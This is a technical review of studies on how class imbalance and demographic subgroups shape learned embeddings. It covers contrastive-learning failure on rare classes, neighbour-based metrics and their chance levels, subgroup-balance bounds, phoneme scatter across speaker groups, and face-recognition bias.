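Many medical datasets have only two classes, people with a disease and people without it. In this setting, supervised contrastive learning can fail much more severely than it did on ImageNet-LT. In *A Tale of Two Classes*, Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested the method on three pairs of classes from a large collection of nature photographs and on four medical datasets. The plants set contains oaks and Saxifragales (a varied order of flowering plants), the insects set contains bees and wasps, and the animals set contains carnivores and even-toed hoofed mammals.

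For the nature photographs, Mildenberger and colleagues changed the minority class's share but kept the total number of images constant, which avoids the difference in total size that complicated the CIFAR-10 comparison. The plants set has about 11,200 images at every share, and 111 of them belong to the minority class when its share is 1%. The team trained linear probes on small balanced samples and tested them on balanced data, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

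| Dataset | 50% minority | 5% minority | 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 93.7% | 56.2% | 54.4% |
| Insects | 93.3% | 62.6% | 56.4% |
| Animals | 80.8% | 54.4% | 56.9% |

Every probe had balanced labels, so the losses come from the encoder. Plants lost 39 points, whereas a rare CIFAR-10 class lost at most 15.5 points through the encoder alone.

A shortage of minority images explains only a small part of this. Mildenberger and colleagues changed the loss so that each majority image had only its own altered copy as a positive, while minority images kept all their positives. With the same 111 minority images, this change raised accuracy on plants to 85.4%, recovering 31 of the 39 lost points. KCL with three positives reached 81.1%.

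The problem is that too many pairs are positive. With a 1% minority, about 98% of random pairs share a label, so training pulls nearly every pair together, compared with half of them when the two classes are equal. Limiting the positives matters much less on ImageNet-LT, where few pairs in a batch share a label. KCL, which limits them, improved on ordinary supervised contrastive learning by 1.7 points on ImageNet-LT and 27 points on the plants set.

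An experiment on the insects set supports this explanation. Mildenberger and colleagues fixed the minority at 5% and varied the proportion of same-class pairs that counted as positive for majority images. Accuracy was 84.1% at 0%, 77.8% at 95%, and 62.6% at 100%. Most of the drop occurred between 95% and 99%, where accuracy fell by 14 points. Using the majority's label information therefore made the encoder worse.

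"Collapse" may be a misleading word for this failure. Mildenberger and colleagues found that their network, a ResNet-50, gives almost all photographs the same embedding before training, with an average cosine of 0.998, so training has to spread the embeddings out. They prove an upper limit on the size of the training signal when embeddings start this close together, and the limit falls as the share of positives in a batch rises. The encoder may therefore have failed to spread the images out, rather than pulling separate classes together. One could check by measuring whether the distances rose and then fell during training, which would mean the classes did collapse.

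### Why the usual alignment measures look healthy

Two older measures of contrastive embeddings did not detect the failure. Sample alignment distance is the distance between altered copies of the same image, and class alignment distance is the distance between images of the same class. Low values are normally considered good, but on the plants dataset both measures stayed near zero at every level of imbalance.

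They were near zero for different reasons. With equal classes, each class formed its own tight cluster, while with a 1% minority, all the images were in one tight cluster. Neither measure includes the distance between classes, so neither can distinguish the two cases.

Mildenberger and colleagues proposed two measures that help interpret these distances. Sample alignment accuracy is the share of images that lie closer to their own altered copy than to any other image. Class alignment consistency measures how consistently an image's neighbours belong to its class, and is 100% when all neighbours of every image do.

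For example, suppose two oaks are 0.02 apart on average under each of two encoders, and other plants are 1.9 away from the oaks under the first encoder but 0.02 away under the second. The class alignment distance for oaks is 0.02 under both, but an oak's neighbours are all oaks under the first encoder and a mixture under the second. Multiplying all the second encoder's distances by ten would raise its class alignment distance to 0.2 without changing the neighbours. Comparing within-class and between-class distances therefore shows whether the classes are separate, whatever the overall scale.

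Sample alignment accuracy is harder to interpret. It fell to about zero on the plants set under strong imbalance, meaning the encoder no longer distinguished individual images. But supervised contrastive learning is meant to draw all images of a class together. It doesn't train the encoder to keep an image of an oak closer to its own altered copy than to other oaks, so an encoder that works well can also score poorly.

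### How well the measures predict accuracy

Mildenberger and colleagues compared five measures with linear-probe accuracy across all seven datasets and all the training methods they tested. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit explains. The first column is the R² for all the results pooled together, and the second is the average of the R² values for each dataset.

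| Measure | Pooled R² | Average R² within datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sample alignment distance | 0.003 | 0.157 |
| Class alignment distance | 0.045 | 0.303 |
| Gaussian potential uniformity | 0.036 | 0.283 |
| Sample alignment accuracy | 0.109 | 0.448 |
| Class alignment consistency | 0.690 | 0.650 |

Gaussian potential uniformity measures how evenly all the embeddings spread out, regardless of class. It and the two alignment distances explain almost none of the pooled variation in accuracy, and sample alignment accuracy explains only slightly more. Only class alignment consistency predicts accuracy well both across datasets and within them.

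This is the strongest correlation between an embedding measure and accuracy in this report, but part of it follows from how the measure is defined. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by a vote among its neighbours, so it performs well exactly when those neighbours belong to the right class. Class alignment consistency is therefore already close to a classifier's score, and its correlation with a linear probe mainly shows that two tests of class separation agree. A developer can use the measure to check an encoder without training a probe, but the correlation does not show that a geometric change causes errors.

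The range of results also helps raise the R². Some encoders in the comparison failed almost completely and others worked well, so a measure that only separated these two groups could have a high R². Distinguishing an encoder that loses 5 points on a rare class from one that loses 10 is harder. The correlation is also with accuracy over both classes together, but a developer worried about a rare class needs to know about that class.

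### Chance levels for neighbour-based measures

On the plants set, class alignment consistency was close to 50% under strong imbalance, which Mildenberger and colleagues interpret as almost equal mixing of the two classes. Whether 50% means this depends on the data used to compute it. If embeddings carry no information about class, an image's neighbours are a random sample. With a minority share of p, the chance that an image and a random neighbour belong to the same class is

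p² + (1 − p)²

| Minority share in the evaluation data | Same-class neighbours by chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 21% | 66.8% |
| 5% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 98.0% |

A useless encoder would therefore score about 98%, not 50%, on data with a 1% minority. For the nature photographs, Mildenberger and colleagues kept the test and validation sets balanced even when the training data were not. The score near 50% almost certainly comes from one of these balanced sets, where random mixing produces a score of 50%. With a plain average over the imbalanced training images, the same failure could have looked like near-perfect separation.

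Calculating the score for each class and averaging the two also gives a chance level of 50% on imbalanced data. With a 1% minority, random neighbours give 99% for majority images and 1% for minority images. The separate scores are more informative than their average. If 30% of a minority image's neighbours belong to its class, that is far above the 1% expected by chance, but most of the neighbours still belong to the majority.

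Even with separate scores, the size of the neighbourhood affects the result. If the data contain 111 minority images and each neighbourhood has 200 members, a minority image can have at most 110 neighbours of its own class, so even a perfect encoder would score only 55%. The number of neighbours should be smaller than the number of images in the smallest class.

The medical datasets complicate the pooled correlation for the same reason. Fractures make up 21% of one dataset, and heart attacks about 4% of another. If the test sets kept these proportions, chance was 67% for the fracture dataset and about 92% for the heart attack dataset, compared with 50% for the nature photographs. Scores would then not be directly comparable across datasets. The average within-dataset correlation avoids most of this problem. It is 0.65, nearly as high as the pooled correlation, so unequal chance levels are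 unlikely to have produced the pooled result.

Purity, the neighbour measure that Laitenberger and colleagues used, also depends on class proportions. Their generated images can change those proportions, so part of a change in purity could come from the proportions rather than the encoder. Subtracting chance-level purity from both the before and after measurements would remove this part.

### One point or one neighbour

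The collapsed plants encoder gave nearly all images the same embedding, which Sansone and colleagues call representation collapse. Automobiles, by contrast, moved toward trucks but stayed as far from horses as before. The plants data has only two classes, so there is no third class for that comparison. A score at chance shows that the encoder mixes oaks with other plants, but not whether it would also mix oaks with birds.

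Class alignment distance helps here, although it is not enough to judge quality on its own. When class alignment consistency is at chance, a distance near zero means that all the images are close to a single point, while a distance well above zero means that the images remain spread out but the two classes overlap. Embedding photographs of unrelated subjects with the same encoder would provide a further check, if the encoder can represent subjects it was not trained on.

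With more classes, the neighbours' labels show which other classes a class has mixed with. On a balanced CIFAR-10 test set, about 10% of an automobile's neighbours would be trucks by chance. Suppose 85% of an automobile's neighbours are automobiles and 5% are trucks under a balanced encoder, but 60% and 30% under an encoder trained with few automobiles. Trucks account for the entire 25-point loss, which is collapse onto a similar class. If every class instead makes up about 10% of the neighbours, the encoder has mixed all the classes together. U_k and class alignment consistency cannot distinguish these two cases, because neither records which classes the neighbours belong to.

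## Patient, speaker and face groups within one trained model

A classifier may confuse two classes that lie close together in embedding space, such as automobiles and trucks or bees and wasps. But closeness can be desirable between two groups of people who share a class. For example, a model that detects pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays has to separate patients who have the condition from those who don't, but it doesn't need to separate women with an effusion from men with one.

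Suppose an encoder reduces each X-ray to a single number. Healthy women and men lie near 0, and women and men with an effusion lie near 10. A classifier trained only on men puts its boundary at 5 and works equally well for women. Now suppose a second encoder shifts every woman up by 6, so that healthy women lie near 6 and women with an effusion near 16. Ill and healthy women are as far apart as before, but the classifier trained on men labels all of them as ill. With some women in the training data, it could move its boundary to 8 and classify everyone correctly. Women's share of the training data therefore matters only with the second encoder, which places women and men with the same diagnosis far apart. (The gender ratio for biographies used a distance of this kind only as its denominator.)

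### Eleven group shares

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the distance between groups predicts how much a group's share of the training data matters. The paper first appeared in December 2025 as *Representation Invariance and Allocation* and was later revised.

They trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then fine-tuned it by training it further on new examples. For each pair of groups, they built eleven fine-tuning sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. In the main version they retrained only the last layer, so the embeddings stayed fixed, and in another they retrained the whole network. Each result is the average of nine runs.

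The four datasets were handwritten digits coloured red or green (odd or even), chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR (effusion or not), skin lesion photographs from HAM10000 (malignant or benign), and online comments from Civil Comments (toxic or not). Alloula and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's performance against its share and averaged the two groups' slopes. The table lists some of these slopes as the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, when a group's share goes from 0% to 100%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative examples.

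| Dataset | Groups | Whole network retrained | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin lesions | Location on the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Skin lesions | Random | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Women or men | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Random | 0.0 | 0.1 |
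| Comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Comments | Random | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The X-ray models did almost as well on women when the fine-tuning data contained no women as when it contained only women. Being rare did not make a group's accuracy depend on its share of the data either. X-rays showing support devices made up less than a quarter of the data, but increasing their share did not change accuracy when only the last layer was fine-tuned.

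Random groups should have a slope of zero, but in the skin lesion data their slope is −1.0, about three times the reported ± figure. That figure must therefore leave out some of the variation, so differences of about one point in the skin and comment data mean little.

### Total variation distance and the accuracy bound

Alloula and colleagues measure the separation between groups with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same region. If a region of the embedding space contains 30% of the women with an effusion and 25% of the men with one, and no region shows a larger difference, the distance is 0.05. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

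They calculate the distance separately for each label and average the results. Without this step, groups with different rates of illness would look separated. In the chest X-rays, about 20% of women's images and 25% of men's show an effusion. The first encoder in the example above would put the average woman at 2 and the average man at 2.5, even though it treats women and men with the same diagnosis identically.

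The distance limits how much a group's accuracy can change. Let ε be an upper limit on the distance between the groups for both labels, and take two classifiers trained on the same fixed embeddings with different group shares. For either group a,

|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

Acc₁ and Acc₂ are the overall balanced accuracies of the two classifiers on the same test data, and Acc₁(a) and Acc₂(a) are their accuracies on group a. With ε = 0.05 and an overall difference of 0.002, the two classifiers' accuracies on women can differ by at most 10.2 percentage points.

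The proof treats the patients with an effusion as a mixture of women and men. If the two groups are within ε of each other, each is also within ε of the mixture. The fraction of women with an effusion who fall in the region of embedding space that the first classifier labels "effusion" is therefore within ε of the fraction for all patients with an effusion. The same holds for healthy patients and the region labelled "healthy", so the classifier's accuracy on women is within ε of its overall accuracy. This is also true of the second classifier, so the two classifiers' accuracies on women differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracies.

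The guarantee is weaker for rarer groups, which are the most likely to need it. If a group makes up a share π of the patients with a given label, its distance from the mixture is (1 − π) times the distance between the groups. For example, if women are 20% of the patients with each label and ε is 0.05, then apart from the overall difference, accuracy can change by up to 8 points for women but only 2 points for men.

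Under the bound, groups with nearly the same embeddings cannot be sensitive to their shares. Separated groups may also be insensitive, because a classifier can ignore the directions in which they differ.

The measured distance also differs from the one in the theorem. Alloula and colleagues reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions, compare the groups along each dimension with a 50-bin histogram, and average the results. Suppose one group's embeddings lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other's at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The two groups have the same distribution along each coordinate, so the measured distance is 0, but they never overlap, so the distance in the theorem is 1. A small measured distance therefore does not guarantee that the bound is small.

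### Small samples and random splits

In a small sample, the measured distance tends to be too large. Two random halves of the same patients fill the 50 bins in different proportions by chance, and these differences don't cancel because the distance adds up their absolute values. For two samples of n examples from one distribution that fills the bins evenly, the expected distance is about 4/√n. That is 0.4 for 100 examples in each sample, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.04 for 10,000, although the true distance is 0.

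The skin test set has 1,000 images, of which 175 are malignant. Under the same approximation, two random halves would be about 0.3 apart by chance alone, averaged over the two labels. Alloula and colleagues found distances above 0.25 for every way of dividing these images, including at random, so the bound allowed accuracy to change by more than 50 points.

A random split provides a baseline because its two groups differ only by chance. The distance between digits below 5 and the rest was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits. The distance between colours was close to that of a random split, so the measurement gives no sign that the encoder separates them. Likewise, accuracy dropped sharply for a range of digits missing from the fine-tuning data but hardly depended on colour. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021) similarly uses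 control groups to decide whether unbalanced test data causes a difference in recognition performance.

However, the random groups were roughly equal halves, while real groups can be much smaller. For example, 3% of the comments mention sexual orientation. If the test set has the same proportions as the full data, about 95 of its toxic comments mention it. By the same approximation, a random group of that size would lie about 0.24 from the remaining comments, compared with 0.10 for two random halves. A rare group can therefore look separated just because it is rare. The random groups should match the real ones in size for each label, which requires no further training.

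### Does separation explain the sensitivity?

Alloula and colleagues found a significant correlation between the groups' separation and the slope of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, in all three real datasets. With so few pairs of groups, only a high correlation can be significant. If each pair counts once, the correlation must reach 0.88 for the five pairs of skin groups and 0.81 for the six pairs of comment groups to be significant at the usual 5% level.

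Loss depends on the probability the model gives to each label, so it can change while accuracy stays the same. When Alloula and colleagues retrained only the last layer, comments that mention sexual orientation had the steepest loss slope of the comment groups, but their accuracy slope was zero. No accuracy slope in that version exceeded 2 points. The main correlation is therefore weak evidence about misclassification, though they found similar correlations after retraining the whole network, which changed accuracy more.

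They considered three other explanations for the slopes: that a group was rare in the first round of training, that the model started out less accurate on it, or that one label was much rarer than the other within it. None explained the slopes consistently across the datasets. But in the comments dataset, the loss slope had a correlation of 0.93 with initial accuracy and −0.95 with label imbalance, so these two explanations can't be separated from theirs there.

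Another possible explanation is that the two groups have different label rates. Toxic comments make up 26% of those that mention sexual orientation and 11% of the others. Raising the first group's share therefore adds toxic comments to the fine-tuning data, which changes the probabilities that the classifier learns. The theorem assumes constant label rates, but most of these comparisons relax that assumption. When only the last layer is retrained, the correlation between the difference in label rates and the size of the loss slope, calculated from the paper's tables, is 0.81 for the X-rays, 0.79 for the skin lesions and 0.97 for the comments. When the whole network is retrained, the correlations are 0.65, 0.39 and 0.91. Label rates could therefore account for much of the pattern in the main experiment.

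The location of skin lesions is a useful test because the two groups have almost equal label rates, at 16% and 17%. Alloula and colleagues describe the separation between these groups as comparable to a random split, yet changing the groups' shares of the training data changed accuracy by 8.2 points when the whole network was retrained. The distance between the groups therefore predicted the effect poorly, although this does not contradict the theorem, which applies to fixed embeddings. The digits support the hypothesis most clearly. Their groups had equal label rates, initial accuracy and shares of the first training set, so none of the rival explanations could have predicted the difference between grouping by colour and grouping by digit range.

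To test whether separation causes sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty to pull the two groups' average embeddings together within each label during the first round of training. They applied it to five pairs of X-ray groups with large distances between them. The average distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average change in accuracy across group shares fell from 1.0 point to zero. Overall accuracy dropped from 79.4% to 73.7%. For X-ray views, the drop was more than 10 points, according to the main text.

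They call this evidence preliminary. The theorem allows any change in accuracy at a distance of 0.87, so it does not explain why the sensitivity disappeared. The penalty may also have removed information about the disease, leaving the last layer with less to learn from either group. A second penalty that lowered accuracy by the same amount without bringing the groups together would help distinguish between these explanations.

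The hypothesis did better in a practical test on two radiology foundation models (large models trained on broad data for use in many tasks), CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Alloula and colleagues embedded chest X-rays with each model, then trained a single classification layer on 16,000 embeddings. Groups defined by the type of image were the furthest apart, followed by age, gender and ethnicity. As predicted, balancing the data by view or scanning procedure raised average group accuracy by more than 2 points with CheXagent and more than 3 with RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Correlations between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. The correlation was 0.78 when they fine-tuned CheXagent with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters.

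These gains compare an equal mix with data that contains only one of the groups. In the main experiments, the loss changed about twice as steeply when a group's share was below 10% or above 90% as it did in between. A hospital whose data already includes 20% side views would therefore probably gain less from adding more of them than a hospital with none would.

When Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, the separation between groups stayed roughly constant whatever their shares, but in CIFAR-10, cutting automobiles to 1% moved their embeddings toward those of trucks. The CIFAR-10 encoders learned from imbalanced data from the start, whereas the fine-tuned networks already had a trained embedding space. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the separation persists because the task requires it, since the signs of disease look different from the front and from the side. Their distance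 predicts the effect of changing a group's share, while the RH ratio measures how far a change in class size has moved the embeddings.

### Scatter within speech sounds

*Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a speech recognition encoder might work less well for one group of speakers than another. The classes are phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. The encoder might place one group's "r" sounds, for example, around a different centre, which the paper calls embedding bias. Or it might place them around the right centre but scatter them more widely.

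The study measured scatter in six speech encoders, using recordings of 951 speakers. For each speaker, it took 30 examples of each of 25 common phonemes and calculated the squared distance from each example to its three nearest neighbours among the same speaker's examples of the same phoneme. This measure depends on how far away the neighbours are, whereas class alignment consistency depends on which classes they belong to.

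Nearest-neighbour distance is less simple than distance from the mean, but it works better for phonemes that form more than one cluster. If half of a speaker's "r" sounds lie at 0 and half at 10, their average distance from the mean is 5, although every example has neighbours at distance 0. Using 30 examples for every speaker keeps the distances comparable, because nearest neighbours get closer as a sample grows.

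Phonemes scattered more for children than for adults, and more for African American speakers than for Caucasian speakers. In the final layers, most phonemes also scattered more for speakers with Latino or Asian dialects than for native speakers. Scatter was similar for women and men. A linear probe also identified phonemes less accurately for the groups with more scatter. Depending on the encoder, the gap in F1 score between the best and worst groups was 2.7% to 4.2% for age, 4.5% to 7.7% for dialect and 1.9% to 3.5% for ethnicity. It was below 1% for gender.

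Herron and colleagues also found that greater scatter correlated with lower accuracy for every encoder and every demographic variable, with p-values below 0.001. Each data point is one phoneme for one group, so phonemes that are hard to identify in every group could produce the correlation even if scatter had nothing to do with the gaps between groups. Comparing groups on the same phoneme would remove this problem.

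To look for embedding bias, Herron and colleagues trained probes on one group at a time. If children's phonemes had different centres from adults', a probe trained only on children should have identified children's phonemes better than one trained on both groups. Training only on children did not improve accuracy for children or anyone else, but training only on adults improved accuracy for adults in most layers. Speakers of each dialect benefited from a probe trained on their own dialect at many layers, mostly early ones, which suggests some embedding bias there. In the later layers, where accuracy was higher, the same groups did best whichever group the probe was trained on. They conclude that embedding bias and scatter both exist, but that scatter is probably the greater obstacle to fairness.

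Accuracy was lower for children, but giving them a larger share of the probe's training data did not raise it, so rebalancing that data would not have closed the gap. Fine-tuning the encoders to remove information about the speaker's identity from the final layers did not reduce the differences in scatter either.

The scatter may partly reflect errors in preparing the data. Software located the phonemes in each recording, and it may have been less accurate for children. If so, some of the examples labelled "r" would contain parts of other sounds, which would both increase the scatter and lower the probe's accuracy. Herron and colleagues also did not vary how much children's speech the encoders learned from, so the study does not establish that underrepresentation caused the scatter.

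### Clusters of faces

*How (Not) to Measure Bias in Face Recognition Networks* (Glüge, Amirian and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of whether the separation between groups predicts errors. It tested the idea that a model whose embeddings cluster by race, gender or age encodes those characteristics more strongly and is therefore more biased. Other researchers had already used similar reasoning to argue that a method removes bias.

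One study compared three versions of a face-recognition network with different embedding sizes, using about 40,000 photographs from a dataset with four similarly sized racial groups. It measured clustering with the silhouette score and two other indices. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, compares each face's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Values near 0 mean that the groups overlap. A face counted as correctly recognized if the photograph nearest to it showed the same person.

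| Embedding size | Silhouette score for race | Recognition, Caucasian | Recognition, African | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.062 | 89.1% | 80.0% | 9.1 |
| 256 | 0.029 | 87.9% | 76.0% | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 0.050 | 88.0% | 79.6% | 8.4 |

The model with 256 dimensions had the weakest clustering by race and the largest gap in recognition, the opposite of what the idea predicts. It also had the weakest clustering and the largest gap for age and gender. But three related models are too few to establish a reverse relationship. The 256-dimension model was also the least accurate overall, so it may have been a worse encoder, which separately made its groups less distinct and its gaps larger. Of the other two models, the one with stronger clustering by race had the larger gap, as the idea predicts.

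Glüge and colleagues suggest that distances within each group matter more than distances between groups. The models recognised Caucasian faces best, and these faces were, on average, further apart than those in the other groups.

*Bias, awareness and ignorance in deep-learning-based face recognition* (Wehrli, Hertweck and colleagues, 2021) is a follow-up that involved three of the same researchers, so it is not an independent replication. It used the same photographs and the 128-dimension network, and added FaceNet, another face-recognition model. It showed that the low silhouette scores had greatly understated the separation between ethnic groups. Simple linear classifiers could identify a face's ethnic group with F1 scores of about 0.95 for both models. The groups are separated along a few directions, which barely affect a score that reflects all 128 dimensions.

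Wehrli and colleagues then removed the separation by projecting the embeddings off the three dimensions that the four group centres span, which makes the centres coincide. Linear classifiers could no longer identify ethnicity better than chance, although a small neural network still could. The error rates hardly changed, staying at about 10% for Caucasian faces and 15% for African ones.

This rules out the distance between the group centres as the cause of the gap, but that distance could hardly matter in this test. The task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and both photographs in each pair came from the same ethnic group. Moving a whole group doesn't change the distances within it. Searching a mixed database would be a fairer test, because separation between groups could prevent matches with people from other groups.

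The models also more often failed to match two photographs of one person when the faces were Caucasian, and more often matched two different people when the faces were African. In policing, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. Wehrli and colleagues attribute the difference to how densely each group's faces are packed in embedding space, since all groups shared one distance threshold for a match. If the threshold is 1 and strangers are typically 1.3 apart in one group but 1.1 apart in another, more pairs of strangers in the second group will fall below the threshold.

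They also report that the Caucasian group covers about 90% of the embedding space, but this figure mostly reflects the same difference in density. They obtained it by generating random embeddings and assigning each to the nearest group centre. In 128 dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to every centre, so the nearest centre is usually the one closest to the origin. The Caucasian group's centre was only about half as far from the origin as the others, as expected if that group's embeddings point in more varied directions.

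Recognition suffers only if different people's faces are closer together relative to how much photographs of the same person vary, so density alone does not explain the lower recognition rates that Glüge and colleagues found. If all distances among African faces were 20% shorter, including those between photographs of the same person, each face would keep the same nearest neighbour within the group. Wehrli and colleagues attribute the gap in recognition rates to a shortage of non-Caucasian faces in the training data, but neither study varied the training data to test this.

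### Which distances go with lower accuracy

| What the distance compares | Lower accuracy goes with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Different classes, such as automobiles and trucks | Shorter distances | The classifier confuses the classes |
| Two groups of patients with the same diagnosis | Longer distances, if one group is missing from the training data | A boundary learned from one group may not fit the other |
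| One speaker's examples of the same phoneme | Longer distances | More examples fall among other phonemes |
| Different people in the same ethnic group | Shorter distances | Strangers look alike to the model |
| The centres of ethnic groups in face recognition | Neither, in the tests so far | Recognition depends on telling individuals apart |

The directions differ because the task determines what counts as a class, and accuracy depends on how far apart the classes are compared with how widely each one spreads. In face recognition, every person is a class, so a dense ethnic group contains many classes that lie close together, much like automobiles and trucks. In diagnosis, women and men with an effusion belong to one class, so distance between them only adds to its spread.

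A short distance between groups does not by itself show that an encoder works well for both. A completely collapsed encoder would put women and men at distance zero, but it could not detect an effusion in anyone. A study should therefore report both the distance between women and men with the same diagnosis and the distance between ill and healthy patients in each group.

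## One worked example under five baselines

The studies so far differ in their data and training as well as their baselines, so their results do not isolate the effect of the baseline. The following example uses invented numbers and changes only the baseline. Suppose a dataset has three classes of equal size, A, B and C, where B resembles A and C does not. A researcher trains a balanced model on all the data and a second model on a version with few examples of A, then computes the average cosine distances in each.

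| Distance | Balanced model | Model with few A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| A to C | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| B to C | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Within A, and within B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The researcher can express the distance from A to B in five ways. Equal angles between three classes would put every pair 1.5 apart.

| Baseline for D(A,B) | Balanced model | Model with few A | Change |
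|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced model (RH ratio) | 1 | 0.75 | −25% |
| Balanced model, corrected for overall contraction | 1 | 0.94 | −6% |
| Within-class distance | 2.00 | 1.88 | −6% |
| Distance from A to C | 0.545 | 0.511 | −6% |
| Equal angles | 0.40 | 0.30 | −25% |

The same embeddings appear to show a large or a slight collapse depending on the baseline, because all the distances shrank but only some of the baselines did. The equal-angle distance is constant, so dividing by it leaves the 25% fall unchanged. The correction for contraction, the within-class distance and the distance to C each use a divisor that fell by 20%, which gives 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94, a fall of about 6%. These three agree because of the numbers invented for this example, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

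The 6% fall also understates how far the classes have moved toward merging. A complete merger would bring the within-class comparison down to 1, not 0, because the spread within the classes would remain. The fall from 2.00 to 1.88 is therefore 12% of the way to a complete merger.

### When to correct for overall contraction

All cosine distances shrink by the same factor if the embeddings gain a component that they all share. Let v be an embedding of length one, and let u be a vector of length one at right angles to every embedding. Replace each v by

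√(1 − s) v + √s u

The dot product of two embeddings v and v′ becomes (1 − s) v·v′ + s, so their cosine distance becomes (1 − s)(1 − v·v′). With s = 0.2, every distance is 0.80 times its old value. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) also note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that adding the same vector to every embedding does not preserve the angles between them.

This kind of contraction loses no information. The shared component is the same for every image, so a linear probe can ignore it and scale up its other weights. Each image also keeps the same nearest neighbours. Dividing by 0.80 removes the contraction exactly, and the remaining 6% is the movement specific to A and B.

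The contraction can still matter for an application with a fixed threshold. Suppose a program treats two images as duplicates if their cosine distance is below 0.5. The shared component alone would lower the average distance between A and B from 0.60 to 0.48, so the program would mistake many more A–B pairs for duplicates. The uncorrected ratio of 0.75 is the relevant one for this program.

The distance from B to C is the best check for a general contraction because it does not involve A. If it had stayed at 1.15 and the within-class distances at 0.30, while A still moved to 0.45 from B and 0.88 from C, rare examples of A would have moved toward both classes. D(A,B) would still have fallen by 6% relative to D(A,C), but by 25% relative to the within-class distances.

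The choice of reference class can also mislead in the CIFAR-10 results. Dividing the automobile–truck ratio of 0.78 by the automobile–horse ratio of 1.008 gives 0.77, but dividing it by the automobile–ship ratio of 0.914 gives 0.85. Ships are a poor reference because automobiles had moved toward them too. The vehicle–animal pairs averaged 0.998, so the CIFAR-10 ratios needed almost no correction.

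Unrelated classes can also move apart. In the simulated graph that Maity and colleagues used, the distance between the two common blocks rose from 1.87 to 1.99 when the first block shrank to 16 nodes. Correcting the RH ratio of 0.63 for this increase would lower it to 0.59 and exaggerate the collapse. A correction makes sense only if several unrelated pairs shrink by about the same factor.

### What each baseline tests and requires

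| Baseline | What it tests | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced model | Whether A is closer to B than it would be with equal class sizes | A second training run, and labels to balance the training data |
| Balanced model, corrected | Whether A and B moved closer than unrelated classes did | The same, plus several unrelated classes |
| Within-class distance | Whether A and B are distinct compared with their spread | Labelled test images |
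| Distance from A to C | Whether A is much closer to B than to a dissimilar class | Labelled test images, and a judgement that C is dissimilar |
| Equal angles | How far A and B are from an ideal in which all classes are equally distinct | Labelled test images, and an assumption about the right geometry |

Someone with only the second model could calculate 1.88, 0.511 and 0.30, but not how they had changed. A value of 0.511 might mean that A had collapsed onto B, or only that the two classes are alike. The last three baselines can therefore describe a single encoder with little compute, but attributing its geometry to A's rarity still requires a balanced model.

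Another problem is that the equal-angle baseline depends on how many classes the researcher counts. With ten classes, the ideal distance is about 1.11, so D(A,B) in the second model would be 41% of the ideal instead of 30%, even if no embedding had moved.

### Comparing separately trained models

Distances may not be directly comparable across models. *embComp* (2019), a paper on a tool for comparing embeddings, warns that differences between embedding spaces can rule out direct comparison of coordinates "or even of the distances between objects". *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) attributes the problem with coordinates to training losses, which usually depend only on distances or dot products.

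Practitioners compare distances across models anyway. In interviews for *Emblaze* (2022), another comparison tool, one image researcher described dividing the distance between two points in a new model by their distance in a baseline model, then examining the pairs with the smallest ratios. This applies the idea behind the RH ratio to individual images. Another participant called the available approaches "very rudimentary".

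The strongest evidence for caution comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. After correction for the similarity that unrelated models would show by chance, the models still agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them. Two image encoders with the same design and mostly the same training data should agree much better, so this result does not invalidate the RH ratio, but it is a good reason to check whether A's neighbours have changed as well.

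Gröger and colleagues estimate chance similarity by shuffling the items in one model. This tests whether two models are related at all, and two versions of the same encoder clearly are. A more useful check for the RH ratio is to compare two balanced models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. If D(A,B) ranged from 0.57 to 0.63 across balanced models, the ratio between two of them could be as low as 0.90 without any imbalance. The same check is useful for nearest neighbours, because *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work in which the nearest neighbours of words varied substantially with the seed.

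### Designing the balanced model

No balanced training set can differ from the imbalanced one only in its class proportions, which would be the ideal comparison. Suppose each of the three classes has 5,000 images and the researcher cuts A to 50, reducing the total from 15,000 to 10,050. A balanced set of 10,050 images has 3,350 per class, so B has fewer images than in the imbalanced set. A balanced baseline can match the total or the number of B images, but not both. Training one baseline of each kind would show whether the choice affects the ratio.

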